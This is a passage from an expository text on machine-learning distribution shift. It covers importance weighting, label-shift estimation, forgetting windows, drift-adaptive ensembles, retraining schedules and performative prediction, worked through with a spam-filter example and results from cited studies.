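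Another remedy is to flatten the weights by replacing each weight w with w^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With λ = 0.5, the weights for the word that went from 1% to 50% become 7.1 and 0.71, and the effective sample size rises from 40 to 600. But this also removes most of the correction, because the model now trains as if the word appeared in 9% of messages instead of 50%.

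The best λ depends on how wrong the model family is and how noisy the data are, neither of which a developer knows. Developers commonly choose it by importance-weighted cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out old examples and weights their errors by w. A few heavily weighted examples can dominate this score, just as they can dominate training. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit linear models with several values of λ and average them instead of picking one. They prove that in large samples the average does as well as the best possible mixture of the candidates if the family is wrong, and that it moves towards ordinary unweighted fitting if the family is right. In their simulations and on one real data set, it often did better than rules that select a single value.

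In practice, w(x) has to be estimated from data. One way is to train a domain classifier on equal numbers of old and new examples. If the classifier assigns a message a probability c of being new, the message's weight is c/(1 − c). For a message with the word, c is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.26) ≈ 0.698, so the weight is again 2.31.

Least-squares importance fitting estimates the weights directly. It looks for a function g that is close to w on the old inputs, and the squared error between them, apart from a constant, is

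½ · (average of g² over old inputs) − (average of g over new inputs)

The unknown w no longer appears, because averaging g·w over old inputs equals averaging g over new ones. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, warn that any error in the estimated weights carries over into the model trained with them, and that estimation is much harder for complex inputs such as images. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies penalising large squared weights during estimation, since they increase the variance of the weighted loss and reduce the effective sample size.

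Importance weighting can also be less effective for large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a range of networks with different importance weights and found that the weights mattered early in training but had less effect as it went on. This happened when a network could separate the classes in its training data perfectly. Once a network classifies every example correctly with high confidence, every loss is close to zero, so multiplying one by 2.31 makes little difference.

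Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of this result, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the effect by penalising large parameters, but they saw no principled way to choose a penalty size that would produce the intended weighting. Reward models are also large networks, so importance weights that are correct in theory may have little effect on them.

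### Correcting for new label proportions

Under prior shift, the developer can correct the model knowing only the new share of each label, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with a pneumonia classifier built when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The classifier hasn't changed, so the patient population must have. But 5% isn't the true rate, because the classifier makes mistakes and was trained on data with very few cases.

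Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the fact that a fixed rule treats each class as it did before, as long as P(X|Y) stays the same. Take a rule that flags every message with the word. It flags 80% of spam and 20% of other mail, so if the unknown spam rate is q, the share of all messages that it flags is

0.8 · q + 0.2 · (1 − q)

If the rule flags 44% of new mail, then 0.6q = 0.24 and q = 0.40. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one equation per label, and the developer solves them together. The rule may be inaccurate, but it must respond differently to each class. The spam filter's original policy of delivering everything would be useless because it flags 0% of mail at any spam rate. The old data must also contain examples of every label that occurs now.

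The spam rate estimate is more precise when the rule separates spam from other mail better. With 1,000 new messages, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 3 points, which becomes about 5 points for the spam rate after dividing by 0.6. If the rule flagged 55% of spam and 45% of other mail, the divisor would be 0.1 and the margin 31 points. Noise can also produce impossible estimates, such as a spam rate of −3% if the first rule flagged 18% of messages. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

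The developer can then correct the old model's probabilities without retraining it. Multiply each label's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. Spam went from 0.1 to 0.4, a ratio of 4, and other mail from 0.9 to 0.6, a ratio of 0.67. For a message with the word,

P_new(spam|word) = (0.31 × 4) / (0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 0.67) = 0.73

This is the correct value, and the filter now blocks the message. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier with the ratios as importance weights. In this example, retraining would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 old messages to 500. Correcting the probabilities avoids that loss, but it relies on the old probabilities being accurate, and many neural networks are overconfident.

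Another method, an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, estimates the shares by repeating the correction. It starts with the old spam rate, corrects the probability for every new message, and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. In the example, the estimates go from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.21 and 0.26, and settle at 0.40. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that this method was clearly more accurate than black-box estimation in earlier comparisons, provided that the classifier was first calibrated so that its probabilities matched actual frequencies.

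Their own method needs less calibration. It counts the labels of the most confident predictions first, then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each one with the label proportions counted so far. They report that it consistently beat EM on two standard small-image datasets.

These methods work only if the change is prior shift. Under covariate shift, for instance, the correction could make the filter block messages that it should deliver. As a partial check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old examples by the estimated ratios and testing whether they now resemble the new inputs. The check is uninformative with only one word, because the reweighted data always match, but with many words a mismatch would show that something besides the label shares has changed. They also advise correcting only after a test has detected a shift, since an unnecessary correction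 adds noise to a good classifier.

### How much of the past to keep

Under the real drift in the spam example, the word is as common as before, so importance weights based only on the inputs all equal 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Weights based on both inputs and labels would work, with old spam containing the word counted 0.80/0.31 = 2.6 times and other old mail containing it counted 0.20/0.69 = 0.29 times. But calculating these weights requires the new P(spam|word), which has to be estimated from new labels. The developer then has to decide how many of the older labels to use alongside the new ones.

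Suppose the goal is to estimate a quantity that moves by d with each new example, and that single observations vary around it with a standard deviation of s. The average of the last n observations has a sampling error of about s/√n. It also lags behind, because its typical observation is n/2 examples old and the quantity has moved by dn/2 since then. The total is

error(n) = s/√n + dn/2

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

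d/2 = s / (2n^(3/2)), so n = (s/d)^(2/3)

With s = 1 and d = 0.001, the best window is 1,000^(2/3) = 100 examples, and the error is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A window of 25 gives an error of 0.21, and a window of 400 gives 0.25. (Minimising the average squared error instead would give a window of 126.) If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long, but the error would only halve.

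In the spam example, suppose P(spam|word) climbs steadily from 0.31 to 0.80 over 4,900 messages that contain the word. Then d is 0.0001 and s is about 0.5. The best window is about 290 of these messages, with an error of about 4 percentage points. No other window does much better while the drift continues, even if the stream has run for years.

Learning theory extends this from a single number to whole families of classifiers. Helmbold and Long began this work in the early 1990s by asking how well any algorithm can learn if the distribution changes by at most Δ per step. Here Δ limits how much the probability of any event can change. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise the result. For a family with VC dimension ν, a standard measure of flexibility, training on the last r examples gives a sampling error of order √(ν/r)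 and a drift error of order rΔ. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error is of order

(νΔ)^(1/3)

This is the same calculation with √ν in place of s and Δ in place of d. Long proved in 1998 that an algorithm can achieve this rate, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is around 1,000 examples and both errors are around 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A more flexible family needs a longer window and still has a larger error, which is a reason to prefer simple models when drift is fast.

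To use these formulas, a developer has to know Δ, and hardly anyone does. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need it. The algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it compares each function's average over the last r examples with its average over the last 2r, and finds the largest difference across the family. If sampling noise could explain that difference, it doubles the window again. Otherwise, drift must have occurred, and it stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. If nothing has drifted, the algorithm keeps about as much data as it can and loses almost no accuracy.

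The result answers a question open since at least 2019, but it doesn't give developers a ready-made window size. The proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, which doesn't affect the rate but could matter a lot with a few thousand examples. The algorithm also has to search the whole model family for the largest difference. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for linear regression and binary classification, but the search can be hard for other families. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) improves the method for estimating how often each of many possible values occurs. It works even if new values keep appearing, as new words do in email.

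### Windows and gradual forgetting

A sliding window of fixed size is the simplest way to forget old data. It suits steady drift when the developer roughly knows its speed. After a sudden change, a window of n examples still contains old ones until n new ones have arrived, so a long window recovers slowly. A window of variable size handles sudden changes better because it can grow while the data is stable and shrink when a detector such as ADWIN detects a change. Klinkenberg and Joachims took a more direct approach in 2000, described in the survey by Gama and colleagues. At each step they trained models on windows of several sizes and kept the size with the lowest estimated error.

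Gradual forgetting keeps every example but gives one that arrived j steps ago a weight of

exp(−λj)

where λ sets how fast old examples fade. The weights have an effective sample size of about 2/λ and an average age of about 1/λ. With λ = 0.02, these are 100 examples and 50 steps, the same as for a window of 100. Under steady drift, the two methods therefore have the same sampling error and the same lag. They differ after a sudden change, as the next table shows.

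| Examples since the change | Share of new data in a window of 100 | Share of new data with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 39% |
| 50 | 50% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% |
| 200 | 100% | 98% |

Gradual forgetting responds sooner but takes longer to get rid of the last old data. It also needs little memory or computation. To track an average, a program multiplies its running totals by a factor slightly below 1 and adds the new example, so it doesn't need to store old examples.

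An online learner that updates on each example but has no way to forget will adapt eventually, as new data dilute the old. After 10,000 examples of an old concept, it needs 10,000 examples of the new one before they make up half of its training data. Such a learner can follow slow drift but not sudden change, unless each update is large enough to overwrite earlier ones.

### Ensembles that replace their members

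A single window setting has to suit both quiet periods and sudden changes. An ensemble avoids this by keeping several models trained at different times and combining their votes. When the concept changes, the ensemble can give more weight to the models that are currently performing well. The next three examples come from the review by Lu and colleagues.

Dynamic Weighted Majority updates after every example. When a member makes a mistake, the algorithm multiplies its weight by a factor below 1, and it removes members whose weight falls below a threshold. When the ensemble as a whole makes a mistake, the algorithm adds a new member. With a factor of one half, three mistakes reduce a weight of 1 to 0.125, and seven reduce it to below 0.01. The ensemble can therefore react to a sudden change within a few examples. Under gradual drift, however, it may add members so often that it becomes slow.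 Noisy labels should cause the same problem. If labelers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, even a good ensemble's predictions will often differ from the labels, and the algorithm will add a new member each time.

Learn++.NSE works on batches, which smooths out some of this noise. It weights each member of the ensemble by its error on the latest batch, and trains a new member on that batch when the newest one is wrong more than half the time. A member that does badly loses its vote but stays in the ensemble, so it can regain it if its concept returns. The method therefore suits recurring drift as well as sudden and gradual drift. How quickly it adapts depends on the batch size, because the weights can't respond to a change until enough of the next batch has arrived.

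Adaptive Random Forest forgets outdated information by replacing individual decision trees. When a drift detector such as ADWIN detects that a tree is out of date, a new tree replaces it and the others remain in use. A false alarm therefore removes only one tree, whereas a system with a single model loses everything the model had learned. Replacing trees individually also makes the forest suitable for sudden changes, where it can replace many trees at once, and for changes that affect only some trees.

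In Khan and Sadaoui's evaluation, an Adaptive Random Forest did far better on a stream with sudden changes than a single tree that restarted after each alarm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing trees gradually, though, because a group of trees usually beats a single tree on stable data too.

With enough recent labels, plain retraining can also work well, as it did in Oda's experiments on the STAGGER and SEA streams. Both sets of results come from synthetic streams, so they are better evidence that adaptation can help than of how much it would help in practice.

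Some systems combine adjustment with replacement. Stanley, the driverless car that won a US desert race in 2005, used its camera to recognise drivable ground by colour. It modelled the road's colour as a mixture of bell curves. As Gama and colleagues describe it, the software adjusted these curves as the light slowly changed and replaced them when the car moved from a paved road to an unpaved one. More generally, Lu and colleagues recommend small updates for mild drift and a new model for severe drift, but they note that few methods use a measure of severity to choose between them.

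### The cost of forgetting

Discarding old data also discards the part that is still accurate. In the spam example, real drift changed the right answer only for messages with the word, so the other 74% of old messages are still valid. Keeping only the last 100 messages corrects the estimate of P(spam|word) but makes the estimate of P(spam|no word) ten times less precise than it would be with 10,000. About 74 of the 100 messages lack the word and about two of those are spam, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.19.

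Lu and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 10. The boundary between the classes moves from x₁ + x₂ = 8 to x₁ + x₂ = 9. Only points between the two lines change class, and they make up 8.5% of the square. A developer who throws away all the old data to get rid of these points also loses the 91.5% that still have the right label.

The alternative is to forget only where something has changed. Decision trees make this fairly easy because each branch covers its own region of inputs. CVFDT, an early tree algorithm for drifting streams, grows alternative branches on recent data and replaces the original branch when an alternative becomes more accurate. Other methods delete only the old examples whose labels conflict with those of nearby new examples. Both approaches need enough recent examples in each region to tell change from noise, so a region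 with few of them may keep its outdated labels for a long time.

In some data, old examples are valuable mainly because of how they relate to each other. Gama and colleagues discuss the Netflix competition, in which teams predicted how people would rate films. Only about 1% of all possible ratings existed, and predictions for one person relied on ratings by others with similar tastes. Tastes drifted, but windows and age-based weights were often unsuitable because discarding or down-weighting old ratings also weakened the evidence of who had similar tastes. The winning team kept the old ratings and combined several models that described the different kinds of change. Preference data for reward models are also sparse, since most people compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so discarding old comparisons could cause the same problem.

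Keeping a long-term model beside a short-term one is another way to limit the loss. A news recommender that Billsus and Pazzani built in 2000 used one model of each reader's lasting interests and another based on recently read stories. A related method, Paired Learners, uses the short-term model mainly to test the long-term one, and replaces the long-term model only if the short-term one is often right where the long-term one is wrong.

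### Reusing old models

Forgetting is most wasteful when an old concept returns. A spam filter with a short window would have to relearn the same campaign every December. Systems for recurring drift therefore store a model for each concept and reuse it when recent data match it. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3 did this in the 1990s, and newer methods also merge similar models to avoid storing near-copies.

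Recognising a known concept takes fewer labels than learning it. Suppose a developer has stored two models, one with P(spam|word) at 0.31 and the other at 0.80. The developer labels 20 recent messages containing the word and picks the second model if 12 or more are spam. This picks the wrong model about 1% of the time, whichever concept is current. Estimating P(spam|word) from the same 20 messages would leave a standard error of about 9 points, and reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 256 labels. The gain is larger for models with many parameters, because choosing between two stored versions is no harder when each took a million examples to train.

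Stored models are only this efficient if the old concept returns unchanged. If the reader of property news starts looking for a home again five years later, she may have children and want a garden. Articles on dwelling houses would be relevant again, but not all the same ones as before. Her old classifier would then be a good starting point for further training, but would perform poorly without it.

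## Deciding when to retrain

Retraining requires money for labels, computing and checks on the new model, but keeping an outdated model also costs money because of its mistakes. A developer has to judge whether the mistakes a new model would avoid would cost more than retraining, which depends on how fast the current model is getting worse.

### How fast models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age on 32 data sets: two weather series from Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. They simulated 20,000 deployments at random dates. Each model was trained on one year of data and tested at a later date, sometimes years later. They measured ageing as the model's squared error at that date divided by its squared error just after training. They used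 only models that predicted well at first and data with no abrupt jumps in the target.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of data set and model type. The paper gives no threshold for how much the error had to rise to count as getting worse, so the figure doesn't show how serious the decline was. Some models declined slowly. Others worked well for a long time before their errors rose steeply. One neural network's errors rose this way after a year, while a linear model trained on the same weather data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened.

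A frozen model's expected error doesn't change unless the joint distribution changes, however old the model is. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift and that its true causes lie in the models. Even when the target has no jumps, the inputs or P(Y|X) may have changed. Their comparison does show that the same drift harms some models much more than others, as it did in the student data.

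More recent results show how much the benefit of retraining varies. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested decision trees on 13 streams whose labels arrived 800 examples late. The table gives the number of correct predictions minus the number of retrainings for six of the streams. The schedule retrained every 2,700 examples, and the alarm policy retrained whenever ADWIN detected a change in the errors.

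| Stream | Examples | Never retrained | On a schedule | On an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 32,430 | 33,157 | 32,538 |
| Weather | 18,159 | 12,454 | 12,585 | 12,446 |
| Insect sensors, sudden changes | 355,275 | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 |
| Insect sensors, recurring changes | 452,044 | 78,499 | 245,533 | 219,997 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 |
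| Poker hands | 1,025,010 | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 |

Retraining tripled the score on one insect stream and raised it by about 1% on the weather stream. On the poker-hand stream, where the data hardly drift, the schedule triggered 379 useless retrainings.

### The cheapest schedule

Suppose that retraining costs 2,000 dollars, and that the daily loss from staleness starts at zero after each retraining and grows by 10 dollars each day. With T days between retrainings, the average cost per day is

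2,000/T + 10T/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = √(2 × 2,000 / 10) = 20 days

At the best interval of 20 days, retraining costs 100 dollars a day and staleness costs another 100, for a total of 200. An interval of 10 or 40 days would cost 250, so misestimating the best interval by a factor of two raises the total by only a quarter. The best interval grows with the square root of the retraining cost, so it only doubles when retraining becomes four times as expensive.

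Teams usually can't deploy a new model on the day its training data end. If training, testing and deployment take three days, the model in use is between 3 and 23 days old instead of between 0 and 20. The delay adds 3 × 10 = 30 dollars a day whatever the interval, so the best interval is still 20 days and the total is 230 dollars a day. Cutting the delay from three days to one would save 20 dollars a day, or 400 dollars over each 20-day interval, so a faster process would be worth up to 400 dollars more per retraining.

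The calculation assumes that the loss grows steadily with age, that each retraining resets it to zero, and that the new model doesn't itself change the data. Sudden drift breaks the first assumption. Suppose the loss stays at zero until a sudden change, which happens about once every 200 days and costs 200 dollars a day until someone retrains. A model's age is then a poor guide to its current loss. The average loss still grows by 1 dollar for each day of age, so the best fixed interval is √(2 × 2,000 / 1) = 63 days, which costs 63 dollars a day, but most of those retrainings would replace a model that was still good.

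A detector could cost much less than the schedule. If it led to a new model within five days of each change, each change would cost 1,000 dollars in losses and 2,000 for retraining, or 15 dollars a day on average. But every false alarm costs another 2,000 dollars, so the detector would cost more than the schedule if false alarms came more often than about once every 41 days.

### Forecasting the loss

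An alarm is evidence of change, but retraining may still cost more than it saves. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a rule that adds a price to the alarm. Let Δ be the accuracy the model has lost and H the expected number of examples until the next change. After an alarm, the rule retrains only if

Δ · H ≥ cost of retraining, measured in wrong predictions

Losing 5 points of accuracy over 10,000 examples means 500 more mistakes, so retraining is worthwhile if it costs less than those mistakes would. The rule's weak point is its estimate of H, which it bases on the average gap between past alarms. When retraining once cost as much as 1,000 mistakes, the rule almost stopped retraining on the forest stream, and accuracy fell to 42.5%.

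Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the performance of both the current model and its possible replacements. They divide time into periods and try to minimise

α · (number of retrainings) + Σ_t (error rate of the model in use in period t)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.1, a retraining pays for itself by cutting the error rate by 2 points for five periods.

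Their method, UPF, starts with a short history of past models and the error rate of each in later periods. A linear regression fitted to this history predicts the error rate of any model, including one not yet trained, in any future period. Its inputs are the model's training date, the date of use, the time between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted. UPF treats each prediction as uncertain, simulates the total cost with and without retraining now, and chooses the option whose 95th-percentile cost is lower. This penalises options that have a low average cost but a risk of a very high one.

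Regol and colleagues tested UPF on electricity prices, flight delays, two sets of online reviews, wildlife photographs and two synthetic data sets. They compared it with baselines that included three drift detectors and CARA. CARA, from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), estimates the loss from using an old model on current queries and weighs it against the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues also used knowledge of the future to calculate the best possible retraining schedule. The next table gives results for electricity prices.

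| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at 5% significance | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrains equally often at both retraining costs because it doesn't account for cost. UPF retrains more often when the cost is lower, but at the low cost it still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule. The reported costs and accuracies imply that each run lasted eight periods. Retraining in every period would therefore have cost 0.8, and would have beaten UPF if it achieved an accuracy above 82%. The best schedule's accuracy was 83%, so retraining in every period might have done as well as UPF.

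UPF's lead when retraining was expensive is also weak evidence. Neither CARA nor the best possible schedule ever retrained, so their costs should have been the same on the same data. They differ by 0.10, which is more than UPF's lead over CARA.

Over the full range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven data sets. CARA was significantly better on flight delays, although the paper's abstract says UPF consistently outperforms the baselines. UPF's biggest gain was on the wildlife photographs, where it scored 3.05 (lower is better), against 3.74 for the best baseline and 2.50 for the best possible schedule. On one set of reviews, it scored 0.1293 against 0.1294. Forecasting seems to help when models degrade in a regular way and the cost of retraining is neither so low nor so high that the decision is obvious.

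### When a schedule beats a detector

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared simpler policies in 3,933 runs, with a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. The periodic policy spread them evenly. A second policy retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN. Each new model took effect only after a delay, during which no other retraining could start. The data were a synthetic stream of 10,000 examples with drift at the midpoint, network traffic records that included attacks, and records of repaid and defaulted loans.

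The table gives accuracy after the drift for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Synthetic, sudden | Synthetic, gradual | Synthetic, recurring | Network attacks | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

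The schedule performed best under both sudden and gradual drift, even though detectors are supposed to be most useful when drift is sudden. The error-threshold policy often used up its budget before the drift. When new models took effect quickly, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never afterwards. This is unsurprising because the threshold on the synthetic stream was a 27% error rate and the normal rate was about 24%. Chance alone moves the error rate in a window of 200 by about 3 points, so a stable model would exceed the threshold in roughly one window in seven.

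ADWIN had the opposite problem, because in a window of 500 errors the Hoeffding limit requires the error rates of the two halves to differ by about 23 points. The gradual drift took 1,000 examples to raise the frozen model's error by about 26 points, so the two halves of such a window would differ by only six or seven points. These results are good evidence against poorly calibrated triggers, but they don't show that a well-calibrated one would do worse than a schedule. The experimental design also favours the schedule, since the drift comes at the midpoint and about half of the evenly spaced retrainings therefore come after it.

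Delays had some odd effects. With a budget of 20 retrainings, the schedule was to retrain every 500 examples, but the longest delay in the main experiment was 520 examples. Every second retraining was therefore skipped, which halved the budget without warning. The same delay raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy under sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7% by preventing some needless early retraining.

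These differences almost disappeared when the model also made a small update after every example. None of the 54 comparisons between policies then showed a practically important difference, and never retraining did as well as any other policy. Dasari used a linear model and labels that arrived immediately, so this result may not apply to large neural networks or delayed labels.

The schedule still did well in Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments, where labels arrived late and most of the data was real. When the score penalized a retraining no more than one wrong prediction, the schedule scored best on seven of the 13 streams and the ADWIN policy on five. On the poker hands, ADWIN tied with never retraining. The schedule also scored best on the insect stream with recurring changes, whereas in Dasari's experiment it came last of the three retraining policies under recurring drift. The difference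 probably comes from the budget, since Sadeghian's schedule had over 160 retrainings and Dasari's had five, too few to follow a returning concept.

As the penalty for retraining grew, the schedule lost its lead. When each retraining counted as 200 mistakes, the schedule's average rank among six policies worsened from 1.8 to 4.0, while ADWIN's worsened from 2.2 to 3.2. However, the schedule retrained every 2,700 examples regardless of the penalty. Under the square-root formula, a penalty 200 times as large calls for an interval about 14 times as long, so this comparison understates how well schedules can perform.

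A schedule therefore works better when drift is steady, retraining takes few resources, or errors are too noisy for reliable alarms. A detector works better when changes are rare, large and sudden, because most scheduled retrainings would then be unnecessary. A developer can also combine the two by retraining at long intervals and again after a strong alarm, though neither study tested this.

A program can also learn from experience when to retrain. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained one to choose between waiting and updating a model that predicts late flights. It updated the model in 1.6% of time windows, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.21. But 17.5% of the flights were late, so labelling every flight as late would give an F1 of about 0.30. Neither policy reached that baseline, so the difference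 between them is weak evidence about when to retrain.

### Cheaper responses

Retraining is often the most expensive response available. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a controller called Drift2Act that chooses among several responses. They set the following costs:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model's confidence levels | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain cases to a person | 0.3 |
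| Adapt the model using unlabelled inputs | 1.0 |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each |

The controller estimates the probability of each type of drift from changes in the inputs, the model's uncertainty and its calibration. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent examples and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. While that limit is below 20%, the controller uses only responses that take few resources. If it rises above 20%, the controller hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a rollback to an earlier model.

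On tissue slides from different hospitals, Drift2Act had a total cost of 24.6 and never breached the 20% limit, while scheduled retraining cost 41.5 and breached it nine times. Without the check on the error rate, the controller's cost fell to 18.7, but it breached the limit seven times. The check therefore accounts for most of the safety gain. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 150 labels to show with 95% confidence that a model with a 10% error rate is below 20%, which would cost 7.5 units at these prices. The savings also depend on the assumed costs, and the main results don't include how many cases the controller handed to people.

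Sadeghian and colleagues' own policy, RAR, can retrain, alert staff or return to the previous model. After an alarm, it retrains only if enough labels have arrived and accuracy has clearly fallen. It then tries the new model on a fifth of the traffic, and later on all of it, before adopting it permanently. A full cycle lasts about 6,390 examples, of which 2,690 arrive while RAR waits for labels and 3,700 during the trials. If the data change again before the cycle ends, the new model may be out of date when RAR adopts it.

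When the penalty for retraining was low, RAR was not the best policy on any of the 13 streams, and removing the trials improved its score on 11 of them. It became competitive only when the penalty was high. On the forest stream, for instance, it beat the schedule, the ADWIN policy and never retraining when each retraining counted as between 146 and 1,706 mistakes. Careful checks are therefore worthwhile mainly when the penalty for retraining is high, or when a bad model would do more harm than these scores measure.

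### How retraining can do harm

A new model can be worse than the old one if it is trained on too few labels. In large samples, a model with k adjustable parameters trained on n examples has an excess log loss of about k/2n, if the model family is right. With 100 parameters and 200 new examples, the excess is about 0.25. If drift has added only 0.05 to the old model's loss, a replacement trained only on new data needs about 1,000 examples to match it. Dasari's loan data show a mild version of this effect. A model that received small updates after every example reached 71.5% accuracy when it was never retrained, and 70.2% when it was periodically replaced with one trained on a small recent sample.

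Faulty labels can do more damage. Suppose nothing has changed in the spam example, but a labelling error marks a third of ordinary messages with the word as spam. The estimate of P(spam|word) rises from 0.31 to 0.54, so the retrained filter blocks every message with the word. Its true error rate is 20%, twice the old filter's. On held-out messages with the same faulty labels, the new filter would still appear better, with an apparent error of 14% against 16% for the old one. Detecting the mistake would require labels from an independent source.

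Sadeghian and colleagues expected faulty inputs to do similar harm, and tested this by corrupting some features of a flight-delay stream. RAR's ability to return to an earlier model didn't help. RAR scored 301,518 points, against 324,879 for the schedule and 327,337 for the ADWIN policy. However, these totals include a long period before the corruption, when frequent retraining was useful. The corruption was also permanent, so learning to use the corrupted inputs could help a model. The result therefore doesn't show whether retraining on a temporary fault is harmful.

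Retraining in response to a temporary change is risky because the change may end before the new model is deployed. If a brief spam campaign raises P(spam|word) to 0.80, a filter trained during the campaign blocks every message with the word. Once the campaign ends, that filter has a 20% error rate until the next retraining, while the old filter's error rate would have returned to 10%. If deployment takes three days, a model retrained on a one-day disturbance such as Cyber Monday is never used under the conditions it learned from.

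A short training period can cause the same problem with seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors followed a stronger yearly cycle and reached higher peaks. Training on at least one full cycle reduces this risk, though a longer history also contains more outdated examples. Keeping the previous model makes a bad update easier to reverse.

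## When the deployed model changes its own data

Predictions about people often change the data a model later receives. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. The resulting change in the data is deployment-induced shift, or performative drift. The formula for the cheapest retraining schedule assumed that a new model doesn't cause this shift.

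*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital examples to illustrate how this shift can affect P(X) or P(Y|X). A triage model may change which patients come to the hospital, which is covariate shift. A model that predicts readmissions may prompt follow-up care that prevents them. This changes P(Y|X) and makes the model look wrong because its predictions helped patients. Conversely, if a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the model looks accurate. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps patients. An ageing population also changes a hospital's data, but this is exogenous drift because it would happen without any model.

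*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate about predictions that affect their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a condition under which a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A graph of outcome against forecast must then meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, and the forecast at that point is correct even after publication.

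### Retraining in a feedback loop

Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to models with parameters θ. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the joint distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying model θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss ℓ on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the data. The map from θ to the data distribution stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution.

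Consider a published estimate of house prices that sellers use as a guide. The model is a single number θ, the loss is squared error, and sale prices have a fixed variance and a mean of 1 + eθ, where e measures the strength of the feedback. The best estimate for any batch of data is its mean, so each retraining sets

θ_next = 1 + e · θ_current

With e = 0.5, retraining from an estimate of 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. At 2 the mean price is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining no longer changes the estimate. With e = 1.2, the estimates are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, growing without limit. Retraining would leave an estimate of −5 unchanged, but it moves any other estimate 20% further from −5 each time. A drift detector could raise an alarm after every deployment even though nothing outside the loop has changed, and each retraining would cause the next alarm.

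Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. It uses three quantities:

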